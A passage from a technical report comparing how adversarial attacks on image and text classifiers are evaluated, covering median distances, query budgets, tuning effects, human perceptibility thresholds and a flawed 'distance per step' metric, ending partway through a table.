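3. If the network misclassifies the image, FMN saves it if it is the closest so far, then multiplies ε by 1 − γ, where γ is a small number.
4. If the network gets the label right again, FMN multiplies ε by 1 + γ.
5. It repeats from the second point with a smaller γ.

The image keeps crossing the decision boundary in both directions, so the network may classify the final image correctly even if FMN found a very close adversarial example at an earlier step.

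Each attack then has one distance per test image, and researchers need a summary that also accounts for failures. Pintor and colleagues enter a failure as an infinite distance and an image that the network already misclassifies as zero. Suppose that on five images, attack A reaches distances of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 and fails twice, while attack B reaches 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 1.0 and 2.2. Leaving out the failures gives A the better median, 0.6 against 0.7. Counting them as infinite distances raises A's median to 0.8, so B's is better. The mean is useless for A because a single failure makes it infinite. B's mean is 1.0, but it would be 0.7 without the most difficult image.

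The median is also the distance budget at which the attack succeeds on half the images, including those the network misclassifies without an attack. On a network with 87% accuracy, the attack therefore needs to fool only about 43% of the correctly classified images within the median distance.

The median doesn't show how an attack performs on the harder half of the images. An attack that fails on 40% of all the images can have the same median as one that never fails, so a comparison should also report the success rate. If an attack fails on more than half the images, its median is infinite.

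### Query-distance curves

A ranking at a single limit might change if the attacks could run for longer. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) therefore plots the median distance each attack reached against the number of passes. These query-distance curves compare the attacks at each number of passes. The paper omits the parts of a curve where the attack succeeded on less than half the images.

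Brendel and colleagues used the curves to test a new attack that combines the Boundary Attack with gradients. It first moves its starting image to the boundary with a binary search of up to ten steps. It then uses the gradient to estimate the direction of the boundary, treats the boundary as locally flat, and calculates the move along it that brings the image closest to the original within a maximum step length. They report that the L2 version generally needed only 10 to 20 passes to nearly converge, while the Carlini and Wagner attack often needed several hundred. In the L∞ tests, PGD was slightly ahead at the very beginning because the new attack used its first few passes to find the boundary.

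Pintor and colleagues, including Brendel, later measured how many passes each attack needed to come within 10% of the distance it reached after 1,000 passes. The table gives their results for untargeted L2 attacks on two networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack. BB is the 2019 attack.

| Attack | Digits: median L2 after 1,000 passes | Digits: passes to within 10% | CIFAR-10: median L2 after 1,000 passes | CIFAR-10: passes to within 10% |
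|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 1.23 | 94 | 0.61 | 28 |
| BB | 1.34 | 24 | 0.63 | 22 |
| FAB | 1.36 | 60 | 0.66 | 18 |
| DDN | 1.71 | 136 | 0.64 | 13 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 4.22 | 799 | 0.67 | 67 |

On CIFAR-10, all five attacks ended at distances within about 10% of each other, so they differed mainly in speed. On digits, BB was much faster than FMN but ended at a slightly larger distance. BB would probably have ranked first with a limit of 30 passes, but FMN ranked first with a limit of 1,000. FMN's lead is small, though, and may depend on the conditions. In the 2019 tests, BB reached 1.15 on the same digits network. DDN and the Carlini and Wagner attack also did better in those tests than in the later ones, so the choice of images or more extensive tuning may explain the difference between the two sets of results.

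Curves for fixed-budget attacks need a different vertical axis, because an attack like PGD doesn't try to reduce the distance below ε. For L∞ attacks, Brendel and colleagues plotted the model's accuracy at a fixed ε, which they set for each model so that the best attack would leave roughly 50% accuracy. This makes the attacks easier to compare, because they all look alike if ε is so large that every attack fools the model on nearly every image, or so small that no attack succeeds. But this way of choosing ε doesn't depend on what people can see. For digits, ε was 0.33, or 84 levels, and for an undefended ResNet-50 it was 0.0006, or 0.15 of a level.

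### How the choice of settings changes the curve

Most attacks have settings such as step size, and the best setting can depend on the limit. For example, an attack with large steps might reach a distance of 2.0 after 10 passes but never get below 1.5, while the same attack with small steps reaches only 4.0 after 10 passes but 1.0 after 1,000. If researchers choose the best setting separately for each limit, the curve shows 2.0 at 10 passes and 1.0 at 1,000, although no single run achieves both results. If they use one setting throughout, the curve depends heavily on which one they choose.

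Brendel and colleagues chose the best setting for each model and each number of passes, after trying up to 96 settings per attack with five repetitions of each. For their curves, Pintor and colleagues chose the best of 10 to 16 runs for each image. Such a curve shows what an attack could do if the right setting were already known. The horizontal axis doesn't include the passes used for tuning, so the best of 16 runs of 1,000 passes is plotted at 1,000 even though finding it took 16,000.

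Pintor and colleagues also compared the attacks with one setting for all images. The table gives median L2 distances after 1,000 passes for an undefended digits network and for Mądry's CIFAR-10 network.

| Attack | Digits: best setting per image | Digits: one setting | CIFAR-10: best setting per image | CIFAR-10: one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 1.41 | 1.61 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| BB | 1.43 | 1.75 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
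| FAB | 1.45 | 1.54 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DDN | 1.46 | 1.47 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.49 | 1.63 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

FMN was best on both networks when each image had its own setting, but DDN was best when all images shared one. BB fell from second place to last on digits and to joint last on CIFAR-10. This may be partly because Pintor and colleagues started BB from randomly chosen images, whereas Brendel and colleagues had started it from the nearest image with a different label. The results for a single setting are more useful to someone who wants to run an attack once with sensible settings. The results per image are better evidence of how close each method can get to the original image.

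In the 2019 tests, the Carlini and Wagner attack was particularly sensitive to its settings. Changing its step size by a factor of ten from the best value made its results almost 50% worse. Changing BB's maximum step length by a factor of 100 in either direction changed its results by less than 15%.

Some attacks also plan their steps around the length of the run. FMN reduces γ according to

γₖ = γ_end + ½ (γ_start − γ_end)(1 + cos(πk/K))

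where k is the current step and K the planned total. After 100 steps of a run planned for 1,000, γ is still at about 98% of its starting value. If the attacker had planned only 100 steps, it would already have reached its final value, and the image would probably have settled closer to the boundary. Pintor and colleagues planned every FMN run for 1,000 steps, so the early part of their curves may understate what FMN can do in a short run. They tried DDN with both 200 and 1,000 planned steps. A fair comparison at 100 passes would need runs planned for 100 passes.

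### Attacks whose ranking changes with the limit

The curves of two attacks can cross, in which case the step or query limit determines which attack does better. Several label-only attacks from 2019 outperformed the Boundary Attack in short runs but not in long ones.

Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019) introduced qFool in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*. It estimates the direction of the boundary in much the same way as HopSkipJump. In untargeted attacks, it then searches straight along that direction from the original image. After about 10,000 queries on ResNet-50, its median mean squared change was 1.03 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.15 × 10⁻³ for the Boundary Attack, so its L2 distance was about a third as large. Liu et al. report that untargeted qFool always needed fewer queries to reach a similar distance.

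In targeted attacks, however, qFool has to follow the boundary from an image of the target class. It did much better in the first several thousand queries, but the two curves crossed at 100,000 queries. Someone attacking a commercial service with a few thousand queries would therefore do better with qFool for both kinds of attack, but a researcher with no practical limit on queries would have no reason to prefer it for targeted attacks.

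*RED-Attack* (2019) describes an attack with a similar trade-off. The attack uses a binary search to find the boundary, changes a few randomly chosen pixels, and checks whether this moves the image closer to the original or farther away. It then takes a large step in the better direction and halves the step if necessary. With a limit of 1,000 queries, its squared L2 distance was on average 96.1% smaller than the Boundary Attack's, which corresponds to roughly a fifth of the L2 distance. But the paper reports that the Boundary Attack finds better images when both can use 100,000 queries.

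The paper's tests of different settings for *RED-Attack* suggest one reason why such curves cross. Changing more pixels at once made the attack faster at first, because a rough estimate of the boundary's direction is enough while the image is still far away. Later, the same setting could make the attack diverge. An attack that makes large improvements early may therefore struggle with the small corrections needed near the end.

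A third case, L-AutoDA, shows that the ranking can also depend on how researchers summarise the distances. In *L-AutoDA*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, write and repeatedly revise the part of a label-only attack that proposes the next image. They kept the versions with the smallest mean distance after 8,000 queries on eight CIFAR-10 images. They then tested the best version on 1,000 images and counted an attack as successful if its L2 distance was below 0.5.

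| Attack | Measure | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-AutoDA | success rate | 0.0% | 0.5% | 80.3% |
| Boundary Attack | success rate | 14.7% | 26.2% | 65.5% |
| HopSkipJump | success rate | 9.2% | 16.1% | 24.6% |
| L-AutoDA | median L2 | 1.53 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Boundary Attack | median L2 | 1.74 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| HopSkipJump | median L2 | 2.02 | 1.25 | 0.86 |

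L-AutoDA had the lowest success rate of the three attacks at 2,500 and 5,000 queries and the highest at 10,000. Its median distance was the smallest throughout. After 2,500 queries, its distances had a standard deviation of only 0.13 across images, so nearly all were around 1.5 and none was below 0.5. The Boundary Attack's distances had a standard deviation of 1.27, so it did very well on some images and very badly on others. The success rates depend heavily on the cut-off. If it had been 1.0, L-AutoDA would probably have succeeded on nearly every image after 5,000 queries, and the Boundary Attack on little more than half.

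Guo and colleagues suggest that L-AutoDA trades early progress for better results after about 8,000 queries, the length of the runs used to select it. This seems plausible for the success rate, but the median shows no such trade-off. HopSkipJump did surprisingly poorly. Its median was 0.86 after 10,000 queries, while Chen and colleagues had reported 0.56 after only 1,000 on another CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifiers, starting images and settings differed, so L-AutoDA's lead over HopSkipJump may be due as much to the test conditions as to the attacks.

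Rankings still change with the limit in more recent work. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) compares label-only attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at several limits. The table gives mean L2 distances for targeted attacks on a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier. TA is an attack from 2021. The two attacks with "Prior" in their names extend Sign-OPT with gradients from two substitute models.

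| Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA | 52.1 | 36.5 | 20.5 | 12.9 | 8.6 |
| HopSkipJump | 61.5 | 44.9 | 23.9 | 14.2 | 8.9 |
| Sign-OPT | 55.9 | 41.9 | 23.8 | 13.9 | 8.3 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 53.9 | 38.4 | 20.7 | 12.2 | 7.5 |
| Prior-OPT | 53.4 | 40.0 | 24.7 | 17.1 | 12.7 |

In targeted attacks, Prior-OPT was second at 1,000 queries but last from 5,000 on, behind even Sign-OPT, which uses no substitute model. In untargeted attacks on the same classifier, Prior-OPT was well ahead of Sign-OPT at every query limit, with a mean of 3.6 against 4.6 after 10,000 queries. Sign-OPT's mean in untargeted attacks was worse than HopSkipJump's after 1,000 queries (51.1 against 37.8) but better after 10,000 (4.6 against 5.6). Any claim that one of these attacks is more efficient than another therefore needs to include the query limit and whether the attack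 was targeted.

### Visibility and convergence

Comparing attacks at a fixed number of steps or queries shows what distance each can reach, but a smaller distance doesn't always make a visible difference. After 1,000 queries, the mean distances in the table for the vision transformer correspond to changes of about 34 to 40 levels if spread evenly over the image. All five attacks would leave obvious noise, regardless of rank. After 20,000 queries, the changes are 5 to 8 levels, and whether they are visible depends on the pattern of the noise and the viewing conditions.

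White-box attacks on undefended models often produce perturbations too small to see. In the 2019 tests on ResNet-50, BB reached a median L2 distance of 0.13 and DDN 0.24. If spread evenly, either perturbation would change each pixel value by less than a fifth of an 8-bit level, which is invisible and too small for an ordinary image file to store. The difference shows that BB is better at finding the nearest adversarial example, which matters for measuring a model's robustness, but it gives an attacker who only wants to stay unnoticed no reason to choose BB.

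A limit can also stop an attack long before it has finished. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack had a median mean squared change of 1.15 × 10⁻³ after about 10,000 queries in the qFool comparison, but 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ after 1.2 million in its original tests. The two tests used different photographs, but the L2 distance was about a hundred times smaller in the longer runs. The Carlini and Wagner attack needed 799 of its 1,000 passes to come within 10% of its final distance on Mądry's digits network, so it may still have been improving when it stopped.

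Researchers can check for this by doubling the limit. If the median hardly changes, the attack has probably converged, though not necessarily near the smallest possible distance. In L0 tests by Pintor and colleagues on another defended digits network, BB came within 10% of its final result after 114 passes and FMN after 182, but BB's median was 94 changed pixels and FMN's was 5. BB's curve would have looked flat for most of the run, even though much closer adversarial examples existed.

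Some attacks stop before they reach the query limit. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes DPAttack, which ends its search when it runs out of queries or when its distance falls to ε or below. In the second case, its final distance is often just under ε, even if the remaining queries could have reduced it much further. To include such an attack in a comparison of median distances, researchers would have to remove the distance-based stopping rule so that the attack uses every query.

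## Comparing attacks with the distance fixed at the threshold

DPAttack stops as soon as the distance falls to ε, which suits a comparison where every attack has the same target distance. Researchers choose a threshold and a cap on the number of passes or queries. For each test image, they record whether the attack found a misclassified image within the threshold before the cap and, if so, how many passes or queries that took. Reducing the distance further doesn't improve an attack's result, since people already can't reliably see the change.

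Researchers who benchmark optimisation algorithms use both designs. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, describe them as two cuts through a graph of the best result so far against the number of evaluations. A vertical cut at a fixed number of evaluations shows how good each algorithm's result is at that point. A horizontal cut at a fixed target shows how many evaluations each algorithm needed to reach it. Hansen and colleagues prefer the horizontal cut because its results are easier to interpret. An algorithm that reaches the target in half the evaluations is twice as fast. If a vertical cut shows that one algorithm has half the error of another, that difference is harder to interpret, because halving the error may be trivial or extremely hard, depending on the problem and on how small the error already is.

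This argument is even stronger for attacks if the target is a real perceptibility threshold, which has a meaning outside the benchmark, and weaker if the target is just a conventional budget such as 8 levels.

### When an attack first succeeds

An attack succeeds when it first produces an image that the model misclassifies and whose distance is no greater than the threshold. Which of these two conditions it meets last depends on where it starts.

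PGD keeps the image within the budget from the start, so the attack succeeds as soon as the label changes. Each step begins with a forward pass on the current image, which also shows whether the model still classifies it correctly. If the third update changes the label, the attack has used three forward and three backward passes for the updates and one more forward pass to detect the change, for a total of seven. Code that checks the label only after twenty steps would record 41 passes for the same image.

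In *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images*, Akan, Akbas and Yarman Vural (2021) use K for the first iteration at which the model's label changes. They call the change to the image at that point the model's just-noticeable difference, but it has nothing to do with what people notice. Their attack has no fixed distance limit, so reaching K counts as a success in this comparison only if the image is within the threshold.

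The image at iteration K shows the first change the model detects on that attack's path, though Akan and colleagues treat it as the smallest change the model detects. Suppose the label changes once every value has moved by 5 levels in the right direction. An attack with steps of 2 levels succeeds at its third step with a change of 6 levels, while one with steps of 4 succeeds at its second step with a change of 8. At a threshold of 7 levels, the attack with larger steps has a lower K but fails because its change is over the threshold.

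The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump start from an image that is already misclassified, so they succeed when the distance first falls to the threshold. HopSkipJump's distance falls mainly at the start of each step, and a step takes more than a hundred queries, so a small difference in the threshold can add many queries to its recorded total. FMN crosses the boundary repeatedly while its distance changes, so researchers have to check whether each image it tries is both misclassified and within the threshold.

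A query-distance curve already gives the median number of queries to first success if it plots the median of the best distances so far. If that median reaches the threshold at 3,000 queries, the attack has succeeded on half the images by then, so the median number of queries to first success is 3,000, counting failures as infinite. A curve of mean distances doesn't give this number, since a few images with very large distances can keep the mean above the threshold long after the attack has succeeded on most images.

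Some attacks can be compared meaningfully only at a fixed distance. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, noticed that PGD run to convergence leaves most values at the edge of the L∞ budget. Their black-box attack therefore considers only two options for each value, up by ε or down by ε. It starts with large blocks of pixels, all lowered. It raises a block if this increases the model's loss, lowers it again if that later proves better, then splits every block into four and repeats. Except where values are cut off at 0 or 255, the distance stays at exactly ε throughout the attack. A comparison of median distances would therefore show no improvement as the attack runs, although it was designed to need few queries.

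### Line searches for fixed-budget attacks

If the threshold is known in advance, PGD can run once with ε set to that threshold, while a minimum-distance attack runs until it finds an adversarial image within the threshold. The minimum-distance attack has a slight disadvantage, because it searches for the nearest adversarial image when any within the threshold would do.

If the threshold differs between images, or researchers measure it only after running the attacks, they can use a line search over ε, as AttackBench does, to find the smallest budget at which PGD succeeds on each image. If PGD succeeds at 16 levels, a binary search over the whole numbers from 1 to 16 takes four more runs. With twenty steps per run, the whole search takes about 200 passes. Researchers can then compare the result with that of a minimum-distance attack at any threshold up to 16 levels.

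The passes used by the search should count only if an attacker would also need to search. An attacker who knows that the threshold is 4 levels can run PGD once at that budget, which takes about 40 passes, so counting 200 would make PGD look five times as slow as it is. The search can also go wrong because PGD is only an approximation. PGD may fail at 6 levels but succeed at 5, and a binary search that tries 6 first would then move to larger budgets and never try 5.

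Another kind of line search shortens a perturbation that is too large. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, describe one for attacks limited by LPIPS. It uses bisection along the straight line between the original and the attacked image, and after ten rounds it locates the point at the LPIPS limit to within about a thousandth of the line's length. The image at that point may no longer fool the classifier, so checking whether the attack has succeeded takes another forward pass.

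### Failures and the average cost

Most attacks fail on some images, and averaging queries over only the successes, which is the easiest way to handle this, can be badly misleading. Suppose researchers test two attacks on ten images with a cap of 1,000 queries. Attack A succeeds on five images after 100 queries each and fails on the rest. Attack B succeeds on the same five after 100 queries each and on four more after 600 each. Attack B's average is about 322 queries and Attack A's is 100, even though B matches A on five images and succeeds on four where A fails.

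| Summary | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 90% |
| Mean queries over successes | 100 | 322 |
| Mean queries over images both attacks solved | 100 | 100 |
| Mean queries with failures charged at the cap | 550 | 390 |
| Total queries divided by successes | 1,100 | 433 |

B does at least as well as A on every image, yet its mean over successes is more than three times as high. This is because A's mean leaves out the difficult images on which A fails, while B succeeds on those images and they raise its mean. An attack could even lower its mean by stopping early on difficult images.

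Restricting the average to a common set of images removes this distortion. Moon and colleagues fixed the L∞ budget and capped each run at 10,000 queries. They reported the mean number of queries on the images that an earlier attack called NES had solved, along with success rates and overall means and medians. But a common set contains mostly easy images and excludes an attack's additional successes. In the example, it makes A and B look equal. The set can also shrink when researchers add a weak attack to the comparison, which changes every other attack's average.

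Counting each failure as the maximum number of queries allowed keeps every image in the average. However, this count is only a lower bound, because an image that is unsolved after 1,000 queries might need 1,001 or a million, or might have no adversarial example within the threshold. The size of B's advantage also depends on the cap. With a cap of 200, both attacks solve five images and average 150 queries. With a cap of 10,000 and no further successes, A averages 5,050 queries and B averages 1,290.

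Plotting the success rate against the number of queries avoids having to choose how many queries to count for a failure. Both attacks reach 50% at 100 queries. A's curve stays there, while B's rises to 90% at 600. The area above the curve, up to a cap of 1,000 queries, equals the mean number of queries when each failure is counted at the cap. For B it is 100 × 1 + 500 × 0.5 + 400 × 0.1, or 390. The curve therefore gives this mean for every possible cap, and it also shows whether one attack is ahead throughout or the two cross. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) plots such curves, and treats success rate, number of queries and size of the perturbation as three separate dimensions of an attack's performance.

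The last row of the table comes from an idea that Hansen and colleagues call simulated restarts. They imagine repeating an algorithm until it succeeds and add the evaluations from all the failed runs to those of the successful one. If p is the success rate, the expected cost is

mean cost of a success + ((1 − p) / p) × mean cost of a failure

For A this is 100 + 1 × 1,000, or 1,100 queries. As Hansen and colleagues point out, the calculation assumes that all runs repeat essentially the same problem. That is a poor assumption for attacks, because restarting never helps on an image with no adversarial example within the threshold. The figure is still useful to someone who has many images and doesn't care which of them fool the model, since it is the average number of queries they would need per success.

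Images that the model misclassifies without any attack also lower the mean number of queries if they count as successes with zero queries. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* leaves these images out.

### Attack strength at equal visibility

Laidlaw and colleagues came close to the full design. They measured how visible each attack was to people, then compared success rates at similar visibility. They tested five existing kinds of attack and two of their own, PPGD and LPA, which limit the LPIPS distance instead of a norm. PPGD adapts PGD to that limit, while LPA adds a penalty for exceeding it, much like the weighted sum in the Carlini and Wagner attack.

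Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then another image for a second. They then said whether the two images were the same or different. Most pairs consisted of an ordinary photograph and its attacked version. In some pairs the two images were identical, and workers called 4.1% of these pairs different. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, with three distance limits for each attack.

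The table shows two limits for each attack, chosen so that visibility is as similar as the data allow. Visibility is the share of attacked pairs that workers called different. Laidlaw and colleagues labelled the limits small, medium and large, and describe limits with the same label as similar in visibility, but workers noticed between 25% and 75% of the changes at the large limits.

| Attack | What it changes | Lower limit: visibility | Success | Higher limit: visibility | Success |
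|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | all values, by 4 or 8 levels at most | 11% | 44.3% | 39% | 55.7% |
| L2 | all values, within a total | 12% | 59.0% | 51% | 88.5% |
| JPEG | the coefficients of a compressed image | 16% | 25.2% | 51% | 44.0% |
| StAdv | the positions of pixels | 17% | 34.7% | 37% | 55.4% |
| ReColorAdv | colours | 14% | 14.8% | 42% | 30.8% |
| PPGD | anything, within an LPIPS limit | 9% | 68.6% | 25% | 91.8% |
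| LPA | anything, within an LPIPS limit | 14% | 76.5% | 45% | 100.0% |

The ReColorAdv results show why attacks should be compared at similar visibility. Under the paper's labels, ReColorAdv is the weakest of the five existing attacks at the small limit, with 14.8% success, and the second strongest at the large limit, with 71.1%. But workers noticed 75% of its changes at the large limit. At visibility similar to the others, it is the weakest in both columns.

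At the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, workers noticed 9% of PPGD's changes and 27% of LPA's. The two attacks differed this much in visibility even though LPIPS with AlexNet correlated strongly (0.94) with visibility over the whole study.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each attack on a classifier trained to resist it, so a low success rate could mean that the attack is weak or that training against it works well. They also tested the five existing attacks on a single classifier trained against an LPIPS attack but none of the five. At the medium limits, L2 again had the highest success rate of the five, 62.3%, and was among the least visible, which is some evidence that its high success isn't just a result of how the classifiers were trained.

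The rates also appear to include images that the classifier got wrong without an attack. The L2 classifier got 24.7% of images wrong this way, and the ReColorAdv classifier 9.9%. Counting only the images classified correctly before the attack lowers L2's success at the lower limit from 59% to about 46% and ReColorAdv's from 15% to about 5%, so ReColorAdv stays last.

The study fixed visibility but not the amount of computation, and it didn't record when each attack first succeeded. The paper's formulas imply that PPGD and LPA did more computation than most of the other attacks, even though they ran for 40 iterations and most others ran for 200. With five rounds of an inner calculation and about three rounds to return within the limit, 40 iterations of PPGD take roughly 520 forward and 520 backward passes, some of them through the smaller network that computes LPIPS. An ordinary 200-step PGD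 run takes about 200 of each. For L2 and L∞, the researchers used a combination of four attacks, which takes a different amount of computation again. The results are good evidence of what attacks can do at a given visibility, but not of how quickly they do it.

### Limits on text attacks set by human judgement

A change to a text is always visible to someone who compares it with the original, so attacks on language models can't have a perceptibility threshold in the same sense. Researchers instead require the changed text to keep its meaning, and software enforces this with similarity scores. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined how success rates change when people's judgements determine the limits on those scores.

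Morris and colleagues studied two attacks that replace words with synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. TextFooler ranks the words by importance and replaces them greedily, one at a time. GeneticAttack keeps a population of altered texts and combines the best ones. Both are meant to preserve meaning, but in one example TextFooler changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one. People rated whether the attacks preserved meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the 4 that Morris and colleagues considered the minimum.

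To find stricter limits, they asked people whether one word could replace another without changing a sentence's meaning, and set the minimum similarity between words at 0.9, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler. They then generated texts at five levels of similarity between whole sentences and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per level. At a sentence similarity of 0.98, people on average agreed that the meaning was the same. They also used a grammar checker to reject any replacement that introduced an error.

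| Texts | TextFooler's success, original limits | Success, limits set from ratings | Mean rating after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.94 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 4.18 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% | – |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% | – |

The target was BERT, a widely used language model of the period. Most of the apparent success had come from replacements that people wouldn't accept as having the same meaning. The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Removing it brought the success rate back to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar checker raised it by less than two percentage points.

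These limits concern meaning and don't make the changes undetectable. When people had to tell altered sentences from real ones, they were right 69.2% of the time with the original limits and 58.8% with the new ones. If the second survey was about as large as the first, which had 2,000 answers, guessing can't explain the 8.8 points above chance.

Equal limits also changed the ranking of the two attacks. The TextFooler paper had reported higher success than the GeneticAttack paper, but TextFooler had a looser limit on word similarity (0.5 against 0.75). Morris and colleagues ran both search methods on 1,000 sentences with the same limits.

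| Limits | Search method | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original | greedy (TextFooler) | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler's original | genetic (GeneticAttack) | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| Set from ratings | greedy (TextFooler) | 10.6% | 27 |
| Set from ratings | genetic (GeneticAttack) | 12.0% | 4,432 |

Morris and colleagues conclude that GeneticAttack has the more successful search method. This is convincing for the original limits, but under the stricter ones the gap in successes is only 14 sentences in 1,000, which could easily be chance if the two sets of results were independent. The methods differ much more in the number of queries they use. GeneticAttack used 42 times as many as TextFooler under the original limits and 164 times as many under the stricter ones. With a cap of a few hundred queries per sentence, TextFooler would almost certainly succeed more often.

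The greedy search used fewer queries under the strict limits, although its task was harder, probably because it ran out of acceptable synonyms sooner and stopped. A comparison of average queries should count each such failure as the full query cap, because counting only the queries used would make an attack look more efficient for failing quickly. Queries per success should be calculated from the actual number of queries. If the means in the table include failed attempts, the greedy search used about 256 queries per success under the strict limits and the genetic search about 37,000.

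### Iterations and image quality in current papers

Recent papers often report some of the necessary quantities without holding the others fixed. *TESSER* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) gives every attack an L∞ budget of 16 levels and ten steps, and compares only success rates. An attack that succeeds at the second step counts the same as one that succeeds at the tenth. These runs wouldn't be a good way to measure speed afterwards either, because each step changes a value by at most 1.6 levels, so no attack can use the full budget before the tenth step.

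Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, report iterations alongside measures of image quality. They restricted FGSM, PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack to a central region of each image and tested them against Inception V3 on 50 photographs. PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack had up to 250 iterations to cause a misclassification. With the smallest region, PGD's success rate fell from 100% to 36%, while the average number of iterations "required for success" rose by 2,258%.

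If that average covers only successes, it understates the extra work. For example, if PGD needed an average of five iterations without a restriction, it would have needed about 118 on the 18 photographs where it succeeded with the smallest region. Counting each of the 32 failures as 250 iterations would raise the mean to 202, which is 40 times the unrestricted average.

The distance doesn't seem to have been constant either. Reddy and Gujral give PGD a step size of 0.01 and a limit of 0.02 in each direction. A single step up and down covers half the permitted range, so the range of the noise could at most double during a run. They report that it increased by 289% for the smallest region, which suggests that the noise exceeded the nominal limit. PSNR and SSIM hardly changed, and no observers looked at the images. The results show that restricting PGD to a small region makes it slower and less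 reliable, but they don't show how much longer it takes to produce a change that people can't see.

### Rankings that depend on the threshold

Even a careful comparison at one threshold may not hold at another. Suppose attack A takes large steps and needs 200 queries to reach a distance of 8 levels but 5,000 to reach 4 levels. Attack B needs 600 queries to reach 8 levels and 1,500 to reach 4. A is three times as fast at a threshold of 8 levels, but B is more than three times as fast at 4 levels, where A would fail under a cap of 3,000 queries. Switching from a side-by-side comparison to a flicker test might halve the threshold.

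The label-only attacks on a vision transformer, compared earlier at fixed numbers of queries, show the same reversal when compared at fixed distances. In targeted attacks, Prior-OPT reached a mean L2 distance of 40 after 2,000 queries, slightly before Sign-OPT. That is about 26 levels per value, which is plainly visible. To reach 12.7, or about 8 levels, which might go unnoticed, Prior-OPT needed 20,000 queries, while Sign-OPT probably needed a little over 11,000.

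A measured threshold also has a margin of error, and the ranking of attacks may change within it. If the threshold could be anywhere between 4 and 8 levels, attacks A and B can't be ranked reliably, however precisely the researchers counted their queries. Researchers might be able to settle the order by measuring the threshold with more observers, but not by testing the attacks on more images.

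## What distance per step measures

Dividing distance by the number of steps would combine them in one score, so researchers might seem not to have to choose which one to hold fixed. Distance per step doesn't seem to have a standard definition in the literature on attacks. *Decision-BADGE* (2023) probably has the closest published measure. It counts the updates a perturbation needs to reach a given success rate and treats a low count as a sign that the updates went in good directions. The definitions and derivations below are therefore new, although they need little more than arithmetic and the triangle inequality.

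### Three quantities with one name

Write x for the original image, x⁽⁰⁾ for the image the attack starts from, and x⁽ᵗ⁾ for the candidate after t of T steps. "Distance per step" could then mean any of these:

- final distance per step = ‖x⁽ᵀ⁾ − x‖ / T
- mean step length = (‖x⁽¹⁾ − x⁽⁰⁾‖ + … + ‖x⁽ᵀ⁾ − x⁽ᵀ⁻¹⁾‖) / T
- mean reduction per step = (‖x⁽⁰⁾ − x‖ − ‖x⁽ᵀ⁾ − x‖) / T

Suppose the Boundary Attack starts at an L2 distance of 40, takes 1,000 steps with an average length of 0.5, and ends at a distance of 4. Its final distance per step is 0.004, its mean step length is 0.5, and its mean reduction per step is 0.036. The largest figure is 125 times the smallest, so readers learn very little from a paper that reports "distance per step" without a formula. The reduction makes sense only for attacks that start far from the original. If an attack starts at the original, the distance can only grow,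 and the reduction is just the final distance per step with a minus sign.

Distance per step also depends on the choice of norm. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) found that several attacks produce L2 distances 70% to 130% larger than others at the same L∞ distance. If all the attacks took the same number of steps, their L∞ distance per step would be equal, but the attacks with larger L2 distances would have 1.7 to 2.3 times the L2 distance per step of the others.

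### Why the score reverses its meaning

Distance per step is an attack's final distance divided by its number of steps. If every attack takes the same number of steps, the division only changes the scale, so the attacks rank as they would by final distance, and a smaller score is better. If every attack has to reach the same distance, the score ranks attacks by the reciprocal of their step counts, and a larger score is better.

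PGD illustrates the problem. A run that ends at 8/255 after 10 steps has a final distance per step of 0.8/255. A run that ends at the same distance after 100 steps has a final distance per step of 0.08/255, although it took ten times as many steps. The table adds two more runs and gives distances in levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Run | Final distance | Steps | Distance per step |
|---|---|---|---|
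| 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 8 | 100 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |

Run 3 has a lower score than run 1 because it ended closer to the original, while run 2 has a lower score because it took more steps. Run 4 has the same score as run 1, even though it did better on both measures, ending half as far from the original in half as many steps. The score adds no information when either the distance or the number of steps is fixed, and it can't rank attacks when both vary.

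Results in *AdvAD* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) show how strongly the number of steps can dominate the score. The attack builds a perturbation from many small contributions, and the user chooses how many. The table gives the paper's results against ResNet-50, with the last column added for this report.

| Steps | Success rate | L2 distance | L2 distance per step |
|---|---|---|---|
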